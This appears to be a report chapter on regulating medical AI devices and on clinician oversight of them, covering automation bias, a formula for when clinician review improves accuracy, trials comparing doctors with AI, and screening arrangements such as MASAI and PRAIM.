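The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the press release compares to a learner driver's L-plates. New AI models would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once they had proved safe and effective. The early stage would involve healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI. In March 2026, commissioners had discussed formally accrediting such providers, according to MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission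 into the Regulation of AI* (2026).

The supervised stage would be a good time to measure automation bias, though the result might understate it because the first hospitals would be unusually well prepared and their staff would know that others were watching. Clinicians elsewhere might check less carefully once the device had full authorisation, since they could take authorisation as proof that it no longer needed checking.

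The Commission recommends continuous monitoring after that, more regular reports on how devices perform, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA.

### What the Commission expects of staff

Healthcare professionals should be able to make independent judgements and challenge an AI's output, according to the Commission's report as summarised in Fitness to Practise News' *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026). They should also have guidance, education and a route for raising concerns. In return, the Commission thinks clinicians are responsible for becoming competent in the technologies their role involves, as they are for other new treatments and equipment.

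That comparison is only partly right, because a surgeon can usually see when a new instrument fails, while a radiologist may use AI software fluently for years without finding out which of its errors they accepted. To become competent in the Commission's sense, clinicians would need feedback on their own decisions, which they can't get unless the hospital collects it.

The route for raising concerns may matter as much as the training, especially for junior staff. The Royal College of Radiologists has promised a national lecture series on AI for all doctors. Lectures could reach many people quickly, but Qazi's trial gives little reason to expect them to prevent automation bias.

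ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Cambridge, warns that having a "human in the loop" can become superficial. A person may remain "nominally responsible" for a decision that the system has already shaped or settled. The commentary calls for policies that protect human judgement, including limits on which actions an AI can take.

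The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. Participants' top priority was accuracy, and they also saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Those two wishes are compatible only if the people overseeing a device correct more errors than they introduce.

### The government's response

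The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the first steps:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 |
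| Consultation on which AI products count as devices, and in which risk class | 2027 |
| Full plan for all 44 recommendations, with timelines and responsibilities | By spring 2027 |

The government has promised only to explore staged authorisation. The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and the regulator test ways of regulating new devices. This phase will focus on monitoring devices already in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

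None of these first steps is about training. The MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) says the recommendations could strengthen training for healthcare professionals and support their judgement. Hospitals will not know who is responsible for this, or by when it must be done, until the full plan is published.

The guidance on changes to devices could still affect automation bias. Suppose an update makes stroke-detection software miss fewer large strokes but more small ones. Radiologists who had learned the old version's weaknesses would be checking for the wrong errors. A good rule on updates would require the manufacturer to test the new version's accuracy and tell radiologists what had changed.

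### Testing the human-AI team

In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA jointly published ten guiding principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. Most concern data and software. For example, one is to keep the cases used to test a model separate from those used to train it. Under the seventh principle, where a person is involved in using the model, developers should focus on how well the "human-AI team" performs, not just the model alone.

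Three other principles affect users. Developers should test the device in clinically relevant conditions, monitor it after release, and give users clear information about its purpose, its known limitations and how to interpret its output.

The IMDRF, a forum where device regulators from several countries coordinate their rules, published its own version in January 2025. This version kept the ten-part structure and added that developers should assess the human-AI team in the environment where the device will be used.

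An invented example shows why testing doctors and software together matters. Two companies sell software that marks collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Each tests its product on the same 100 X-rays with a collapsed lung, first with the software alone and then with emergency doctors using it. Without software, the doctors find 85 of the 100.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs that the software marks | 92 | 88 |
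| Marked cases that the doctors confirm | 90 of 92 | 86 of 88 |
| Unmarked cases that the doctors find themselves | 1 of 8 | 8 of 12 |
| All cases that the doctors find with the software | 91 | 94 |

Product A marks four more collapsed lungs than product B when each model is tested alone, but doctors using product B find three more than doctors using product A. Perhaps doctors keep looking when they can see which parts of an image product B could not assess, but feel reassured when product A shows a clean screen. If the two products raise equal numbers of false alarms, a hospital that saw only the first row would buy the wrong one.

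The third row directly measures errors of omission, which the first and last rows would not reveal. As with the FDA's reader studies, the principle would be more useful if it recommended reporting results separately for the cases that the device gets wrong.

Under the wording the IMDRF added in 2025, a manufacturer that sells to emergency departments should test its software with emergency doctors, in conditions like the ones they work in. Results from tests on specialist radiologists in a quiet room might not apply to emergency doctors on a night shift.

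Neither version is binding or sets a required level of team performance. To reject a device under the principle, a regulator would have to decide whether the team must outperform the unaided clinician, the device alone, or both. The choice would matter for Product A, whose team outperforms the doctors but not the software.

### The Dresden guide

In 2026, Rebecca Mathias, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues at TU Dresden, Oxford and Geneva University Hospital published a practical guide in *NEJM AI* for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their devices. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises the seven risks the guide covers. The examples below are invented.

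| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | A doctor reads a score of 30 as a 30% chance of disease, but the score only ranks patients |
| Miscalibrated trust | Nurses ignore a sepsis alarm that is usually right |
| Automation bias | A radiologist accepts a "normal" result without searching the scan |
| Deskilling | A doctor who has long used software to read heart tracings can no longer read them well alone |
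| Technostress | Constant prompts leave a nurse exhausted |
| Indication creep | A clinic uses software on children that the manufacturer tested only on adults |
| Changes to the system or its operating modes | A doctor believes the software is checking for bleeding when it is set to look only for fractures |

In the guide, miscalibrated trust includes relying too heavily on a device, and a clinician who does so will often show automation bias as well. Despite this overlap, listing trust separately is useful because trust can also be too low, as in the sepsis example.

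The guide asks manufacturers to define who will use the device, where, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system. For a fracture detector, the manufacturer could state that the software looks for broken bones and the doctor checks the rest of the image. Results should be easy to understand and fit into existing clinical work. Manufacturers should provide training where users need it, and a safe fallback for when the system fails.

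The guide recommends systematic checks for misuse and over-reliance after a device goes on sale, with corrections where necessary. It also advises manufacturers to explain changes to the system openly so that hospitals can adjust how they work. Manufacturers would need hospitals' records to check for over-reliance, so this advice would work best alongside the kind of contract the National Commission recommends.

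Gilbert's team based the guide on existing standards, regulatory guidelines, published research and discussions with experts. The team plans to try the recommendations on real devices next. Until then, there is no direct evidence that following the guide makes clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. The guide's main advantage over the ten principles is that it lists specific ways in which the human-AI team can fail, so an evaluator can ask a manufacturer for evidence on each one.

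### World Health Organization guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health in 2021. Its first principle is that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. The guidance also says that those responsible for an AI system should make sure appropriately trained people use it under appropriate conditions. It adds that governments and companies should help health workers adapt to AI, including through training.

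In January 2024, the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance warns of automation bias, in which health workers or patients may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught or improperly hand over difficult choices to the model.

The second form goes beyond the usual definition. A doctor might ask a chatbot whether to stop treating a dying patient, then follow its advice without weighing what the patient and family want. The advice might be medically reasonable, with no error to catch, so a test that compares clinicians' answers with a correct diagnosis would not detect this failure.

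WHO guidance does not bind governments, manufacturers or hospitals. It may have the most influence in countries whose regulators have few staff and no AI rules of their own, since those regulators can adopt its recommendations instead of writing rules from scratch.

### The main texts compared

| Text | Who it addresses | Binding? | Names automation bias? | Requires training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
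| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Manufacturers in Great Britain | Yes | No | No, but manufacturers must consider users' training |
| MHRA human factors guidance (2017) | Manufacturers | No | No | No |
| National Commission's recommendations (2026) | Government, MHRA, manufacturers, healthcare providers and professionals | No, though the government has accepted them | Responses to its call for evidence do | Recommends it |
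| Good machine learning practice principles (2021 and 2025) | Mainly manufacturers | No | Not in the ten headings | No |
| Dresden guide (2026) | Manufacturers and evaluators | No | Yes | Recommends it where users need it |
| WHO guidance (2021 and 2024) | Governments, developers and healthcare providers | No | Yes, in 2024 | Recommends it |

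## Studies in which the algorithm is more accurate than the clinician

Rules on human oversight generally assume that a clinician who checks a device's output makes the final decision more accurate. This may not be true when the device is more accurate than the clinician, because the clinician will reject some correct outputs as well as some wrong ones.

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that AI working alone will soon provide better care in tasks such as diagnosis than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI. Their essay, Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, says that keeping humans in the loop to correct errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla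 has invested in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop". He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but their wishes do not show whether a doctor's review makes the diagnosis more accurate.

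### When a review adds accuracy

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the effect of a review depends on three numbers:

- *a*, the device's accuracy
- *h*, the share of its wrong outputs that the clinician overrides
- *f*, the share of its right outputs that the clinician overrides

The final decision is right when the clinician accepts a right output or overrides a wrong one, so:

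team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Compared with using the device alone, the review gains (1 − *a*)*h* and loses *af*. It therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*, which is the same as:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs the device produces for each wrong one. It is 4 for a device that is 80% accurate and 19 for one that is 95% accurate.

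| Device accuracy | Wrong outputs overridden (*h*) | Right outputs overridden (*f*) | *h*/*f* | Needed to help | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 5% | 8 | More than 4 | 84% |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 8 | More than 19 | 92.25% |
| 95% | 40% | 1% | 40 | More than 19 | 96.05% |

A clinician who catches the same share of errors and rejects the same share of correct outputs with both devices can improve on one that is 80% accurate but do worse than one that is 95% accurate. To improve on the more accurate device while catching the same share of errors, the clinician has to reject fewer correct outputs. If a clinician catches 40% of errors, overriding the device improves overall accuracy only if they reject less than 10% of the correct outputs of an 80% accurate device, about 2% for a 95% accurate device and 0.4% for a 99% accurate device.

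The formula also shows how the two hypothetical hospitals differ, although both had a 12% override rate and a device that was right 90% of the time. Staff at hospital A raised accuracy to 94%, while staff at hospital B lowered it to 80%.

A clinician who overrides the device at every disagreement will be exactly as accurate as they would be alone, because the final answer is always theirs. To do better than a more accurate device, clinicians have to accept its answer in most disagreements and overrule it mainly when they have good reason to. This is difficult but possible, so Emanuel's conclusion depends on how selectively clinicians override the device, not just on the device being more accurate.

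### What the formula leaves out

Accuracy gives all errors equal weight. Suppose a device labels 950 screening scans normal, and ten of those patients have cancer. A radiologist overrides the label for four of the ten and for 20 of the 940 healthy patients. The review removes four errors and adds 20, so accuracy falls. But many people would consider 20 unnecessary recalls worthwhile to find four cancers.

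It also treats *h* as a fixed number, although *h* depends on whether the clinician and the device make the same mistakes. If both miss a faint cancer, the review cannot correct the error. Testing clinicians without the device may overestimate *h*, since Taib's mammogram readers caught fewer of the software's missed cancers when they used it.

Clinicians may also have information that the device lacks, such as that the patient had surgery last year or that a nurse mislabelled a sample. This could raise *h* considerably in a clinic, but a study in which clinicians see only the images would not measure this benefit.

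When more than two diagnoses are possible, a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, so *h* should include only the overrides that end in the right diagnosis.

### Averages across many experiments

The main evidence behind Emanuel's argument is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before current language models, and at least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A negative figure means people and AI together did worse.

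| Team compared with | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People usually performed better with AI than without it, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, the two together usually performed worse than the AI alone. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that its device improves doctors' accuracy even if the device would have been more accurate without them.

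Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the same screen design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. They were 81% accurate at identifying birds on their own and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

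These averages cover only the arrangements that researchers tested. In more than 95% of them, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because it measures them against whichever scored higher, the person or the AI, and in a small experiment that higher score may be partly luck.

Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants saw the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

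Teams did worst when they received explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although its credible interval included zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, the result gives hospitals a reason to show staff the confirmed diagnoses for cases they have reviewed.

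A 2025 meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies reached a conclusion similar to Vaccaro's. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. Medical Economics reports that, on average, the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

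### Doctors working with language models

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two of the best-known trials of doctors using a chatbot, both with GPT-4, which is now old. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further tests.

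The table also includes the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used the same six diagnostic cases with a customised GPT-4, and a study of 20 doctors using an older Google model. The Google figures come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
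| Goh, treatment and tests | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Google model, right diagnosis among top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In all four comparisons, the AI working alone scored highest. Its lead over assisted doctors was negligible for treatment decisions, and in Everett's trial it could have been due to chance.

Goh's diagnostic trial is the most striking because doctors barely improved when they had access to GPT-4, even though the model scored 92% on its own. One possible reason is that the researchers refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test either explanation.

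Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the customised system, which compared the doctor's reasoning with its own and listed the disagreements. The doctors in Everett's trial may also have been better at using AI, as 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial in late 2023. Among doctors who gave an answer before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

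In the treatment trial, the doctors' gain may partly reflect the marking, which gave credit for correct points and did not penalise wrong ones, so longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 percentage points to 3.7. Reviewers judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, about the same as for answers written without it (7.5%).

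Researchers have since compared doctors with newer models, mostly with each working alone. These results are from the same *Nature Medicine* comment, and the original papers were published in 2026.

| Test | AI | Doctors | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis at emergency triage, 76 real cases | OpenAI o1 | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Diagnosis from stored emergency records, 311 cases | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 78.1% | 87.8% |
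| Appropriate treatment plan at first visit, patient actors | Gemini 1.5 Flash, adapted | 72% | 95% |
| Right diagnosis among top three, patient actors | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 80% |

These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reports that Microsoft's new system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In a simulation, it diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly (*Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, WFMD, 2026).

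Tests on written cases show that AI often diagnoses them better than doctors do. These tests do not measure what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared AI-assisted doctors with AI alone and found no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either.

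### Cardiologists who overrode correct outputs

Automation bias would lower *h*, because clinicians would accept more wrong outputs. Under-reliance raises *f*, and a trial of heart scans suggests that under-reliance can lose much of the benefit of an accurate device.

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that detects severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve. The software uses the measurements from an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), not the images. Five cardiologists at a hospital in Arkansas each read 200 echocardiograms twice, once with the software's result and once without, with a four-week break between rounds. An expert panel had judged that 100 of the scans showed severe stenosis.

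| Severe cases found | Cardiologists alone | Cardiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 100% |
| 47 with high gradient | 94.0% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 53 with low gradient | 66.4% | 71.7% | 100% |

In low-gradient cases, the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than doctors expect in severe disease, which makes the condition easier to miss. None of the improvements was statistically significant, and neither was the rise in the trial's main measure, the area under the curve (AUROC), from 0.865 to 0.883. An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of severe cases from the rest.

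The software flagged every severe case, so cardiologists who missed one while using it had overridden a correct output. They missed 16.2% of readings of severe cases with the software and 20.6% without it, so the correct flags prevented only about a fifth of their misses.

The most experienced cardiologists barely changed their reports. Playford and colleagues suggest that these cardiologists' habits were too well established, but the link with experience was not statistically significant, and there were only five readers. The researchers also report a significant improvement after leaving out one cardiologist whose accuracy had worsened, but excluding a reader for a bad result makes the software look more helpful than it was.

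Some scepticism was justified, because the software also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases as likely to be severe. These patients had signs of heart damage and may have needed closer attention, but the flags were wrong by the panel's standard. The software was right on 182 of the 200 scans (91%), so to improve accuracy, a review would have to catch wrong outputs at more than about ten times the rate at which it rejected right ones.

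The software also cut average reading time from 6.0 minutes to 4.5, and the cardiologists' referrals for further investigation matched the severe cases better. Some patients might therefore get the right follow-up even if the report understated their disease.

Radiologists have also given accurate AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which the AI alone had a better AUROC than 78% of them. Showing the radiologists its results did not improve their accuracy on average. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, but its advice did harm when it was uncertain.

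Individual readers also differ from that average. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* reports that AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. A hospital would therefore need to estimate *h* and *f* for individual readers, or at least for groups of them, to know whose reviews were helping.

### Checking claims that an algorithm is better

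A claim that an algorithm is more accurate than a clinician depends on who decides what the right answer is. In the echocardiogram trial, a cardiologist who disagreed with the expert panel was wrong by definition. The panel had no results from further tests, such as a stress echocardiogram, that might have settled difficult cases.

The software also had an advantage in matching the panel's diagnoses, which makes its perfect score on low-gradient severe stenosis less impressive. The study defined these cases partly by a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less. The developers had trained the software to predict that threshold, and the software also applies guideline cut-offs for valve area directly.

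Case selection probably helped too. The researchers replaced eight scans because the panel could not determine their severity from the images, whereas a hospital has to report on such patients or send them for more tests. In an earlier US validation, the software found 82.2% of severe cases, not 100%. Echo IQ, which makes the software, sponsored the new trial. One author was an Echo IQ employee, and two others had received consulting fees from the company.

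A biopsy or operation may give a firmer diagnosis than a panel, but doctors do not perform one on everyone. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that studies can exclude the low-risk patients for whom avoiding a biopsy matters most. They describe a model with an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.839 for radiologists, but its reported reduction in biopsies was simulated, not observed in patients. A thyroid model may also lead to unnecessary treatment by correctly identifying cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

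An overall score can hide large differences between groups of patients. In the echocardiogram trial, the AI's lead over unaided cardiologists was six percentage points in high-gradient cases and almost 34 in low-gradient ones. About 87% of the patients were white, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the result holds in other ethnic groups.

Accuracy can also fall when a device moves to a new site or receives different images. In one study that Li and Wang describe, a model read images of the same 100 thyroid slides taken with a scanner and with a smartphone. Its AUROC was 0.978 on the scanner images and 0.895 on the smartphone images. Training it on images with varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 0.960.

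Pooling studies does not remove these problems. In *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (2026), AI found 88% of pancreatic cancers across eight studies and clinicians found 77%. The studies used different kinds of scan and clinicians with different levels of experience, and did not formally test the difference on matched cases.

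Published cases may have appeared in a language model's training data. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a study in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. It also cites a meta-analysis in which expert doctors outperformed AI, though most of its 83 studies tested models that are now old.

Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the more recent results. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview on 143 published cases. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagnostic cases Goh used had never been public.

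The doctors in a comparison may also work under artificial limits. Medical Economics describes a test in which Microsoft's diagnostic system was correct about four times as often as the doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In several of the Google tests, doctors had to interview patient actors by text chat and could not examine them.

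Brodeur's emergency department experiment is stronger evidence because it used real patients' records, and the doctors who marked the answers could rarely tell whether a person or the AI had written them. In the final version, the AI's lead at triage was about nine patients out of 76. In the preprint, the lead narrowed as more information became available, and at admission the AI was right in 79.7% of cases and the two doctors in 75.9% and 68.4%.

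The AI saw only text. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency doctors often focus on who needs immediate treatment or admission, not on naming the exact disease. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the most dangerous diagnoses to miss. A model that scores well on diagnosis can also give dangerous advice. The *Nature Medicine* comment cites a test of 31 language models on 100 real consultations, in which their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

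According to the medical reference service epocrates, Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and doctors work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The exception matters because many of the devices hospitals already use interpret scans.

### When the combination does better than either

Together, doctors and AI can outperform either alone when they make different mistakes and there is a good way to choose between their answers. An older study of suspicious skin lesions included 302 doctors from 41 countries. HealthExec's *Skin lesions best assessed by human-AI combo* reports that doctors using AI were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, and that the least experienced doctors benefited most.

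Human and AI diagnoses can be combined without leaving the final choice to the doctor. In a study of more than 2,100 written cases, researchers collected diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models, then simulated different ways of combining them. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (analytica-world) reports that groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but that humans often knew the answer when the AI failed. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* reports that combining one clinician's diagnoses with one model's was more accurate than either alone.

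These clinicians were not reviewing the AI's answers, so they could not abandon a correct diagnosis because the AI disagreed, or dismiss a correct one from the AI. Berger and colleagues note that researchers have often found gains from combining independent judgements statistically. The result is therefore good evidence that doctors still know things that AI misses, but weak evidence that they would use this knowledge well when checking AI output.

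Doctors may find it easier to improve on AI when they can keep part of its work. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were at least 4 for AI drafts revised by doctors, compared with 64.6% for text written by doctors alone and 53.3% for AI alone. A doctor revising a draft can correct one sentence and leave the rest, whereas a cardiologist deciding whether a valve is severely narrowed has to accept or reject the AI's whole answer.

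## Ways to arrange oversight of a device that outperforms its users

If checking every output can make an accurate device's decisions worse, a hospital has to choose more carefully what its clinicians check. It has four main options, which it can combine.

| Arrangement | Who decides a case | How people catch the device's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician decides every case | The clinician | By judging each output |
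| Work is divided by case | Clinicians, after the device has sorted the cases | By putting more readers on riskier cases |
| The device acts alone within limits | The device, for one narrow group of cases | By restricting what it may decide and following patients up |
| People oversee the system | The device or a clinician | By auditing samples and watching for changes |

### A clinician decides every case

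Hospitals use most devices this way now. The patient has a named person who can explain the decision and answer for it. Members of the public in the Health Foundation's workshops wanted human oversight. The clinician may also have information that the device lacks. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* adds that human errors often come from fatigue or distraction, while AI errors often come from missing context or unfamiliar cases, so each can catch some of the other's errors.

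But under the override formula, the more accurate the device is, the more selective clinicians have to be about overriding it, and the cardiologists in Playford's trial overrode many correct flags.

Better software design might make clinicians more selective. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. Those who used the AI viewer, made by Vara, first judged the scan without any marks on it. If they called it unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared and marked the region. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

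At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women. The software showed 2,233 alerts, fewer than one for every 100 women, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell whether those rejections spared healthy women a recall or missed cancers, and they planned two to three years of follow-up to find out. Without that information, nobody can determine whether the radiologists' final decisions improved on the software's alerts.

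### Work is divided by case

A safety net still requires two radiologists to read every scan, even though most are normal. MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The software scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

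*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection rates come from Sánchez, and the interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

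| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, total | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University describes the second row as 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

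Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. With AI, that was 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but only about a third of it comes from having fewer interval cancers. The rest comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed anyone. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

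A single reader has no colleague to catch a missed cancer, and in Taib's experiment radiologists missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. If such misses had been common in MASAI, interval cancers should have risen, but they did not rise noticeably. This is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, although the trial can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking them.

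In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed separating the work further by giving AI and radiologists distinct tasks instead of having both work on the same decision. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar says in a press release from RSNA (2025), the radiology society that publishes the journal. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes one of their models, in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

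A radiologist who never sees the AI's output can't defer to it or wrongly dismiss it. But somebody has to know in advance which scans the AI can handle. The editorial is a proposal, so it does not establish which scans those are.

PRAIM gives some idea of where oversight might be directed. Besides providing the safety net, Vara's software tagged 56.7% of scans as "normal", but radiologists still read them all. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 of the 154,891 tagged scans to a consensus meeting and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net.

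Eisemann's group then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Compared with ordinary double reading, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%), with 15.0% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading. Detection was 17.6% higher when radiologists read every scan.

These results are less certain than MASAI's because radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI viewer. Some used it for scans tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers, two of whom worked for Vara, adjusted for this, and the result held in several checks. The calculation also counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it omits any that both they and the software missed.

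The normal tags may have caused some automation bias. Radiologists found cancer in about 13 of every 100,000 tagged scans in the AI group and about 23 of every 100,000 in the control group. This difference rests on only 45 cancers, and the choice of viewer could explain it. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags "may exploit automation bias" by discouraging unnecessary recalls. If so, the tags could also discourage a few necessary recalls, and a radiologist's glance at a tagged scan would be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

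### The device acts alone within limits

If clinicians add little on some cases, a hospital could let the device decide those cases alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first device to work this way, IDx-DR, which photographs the eyes of people with diabetes and either refers them to a specialist or advises another test in a year. Sánchez summarises the trial that supported the authorisation, which tested the device on 900 people against targets agreed with the FDA in advance. The device detected 87.2% of people with the eye disease it screens for and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist checked its results at the clinic.

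The device missed about one in eight patients with the disease. This is easier to accept because it looks for only one disease, a specialist examines the patients it refers, and those it clears are due for another test. A fair comparison would also include patients who would otherwise have had no eye test.

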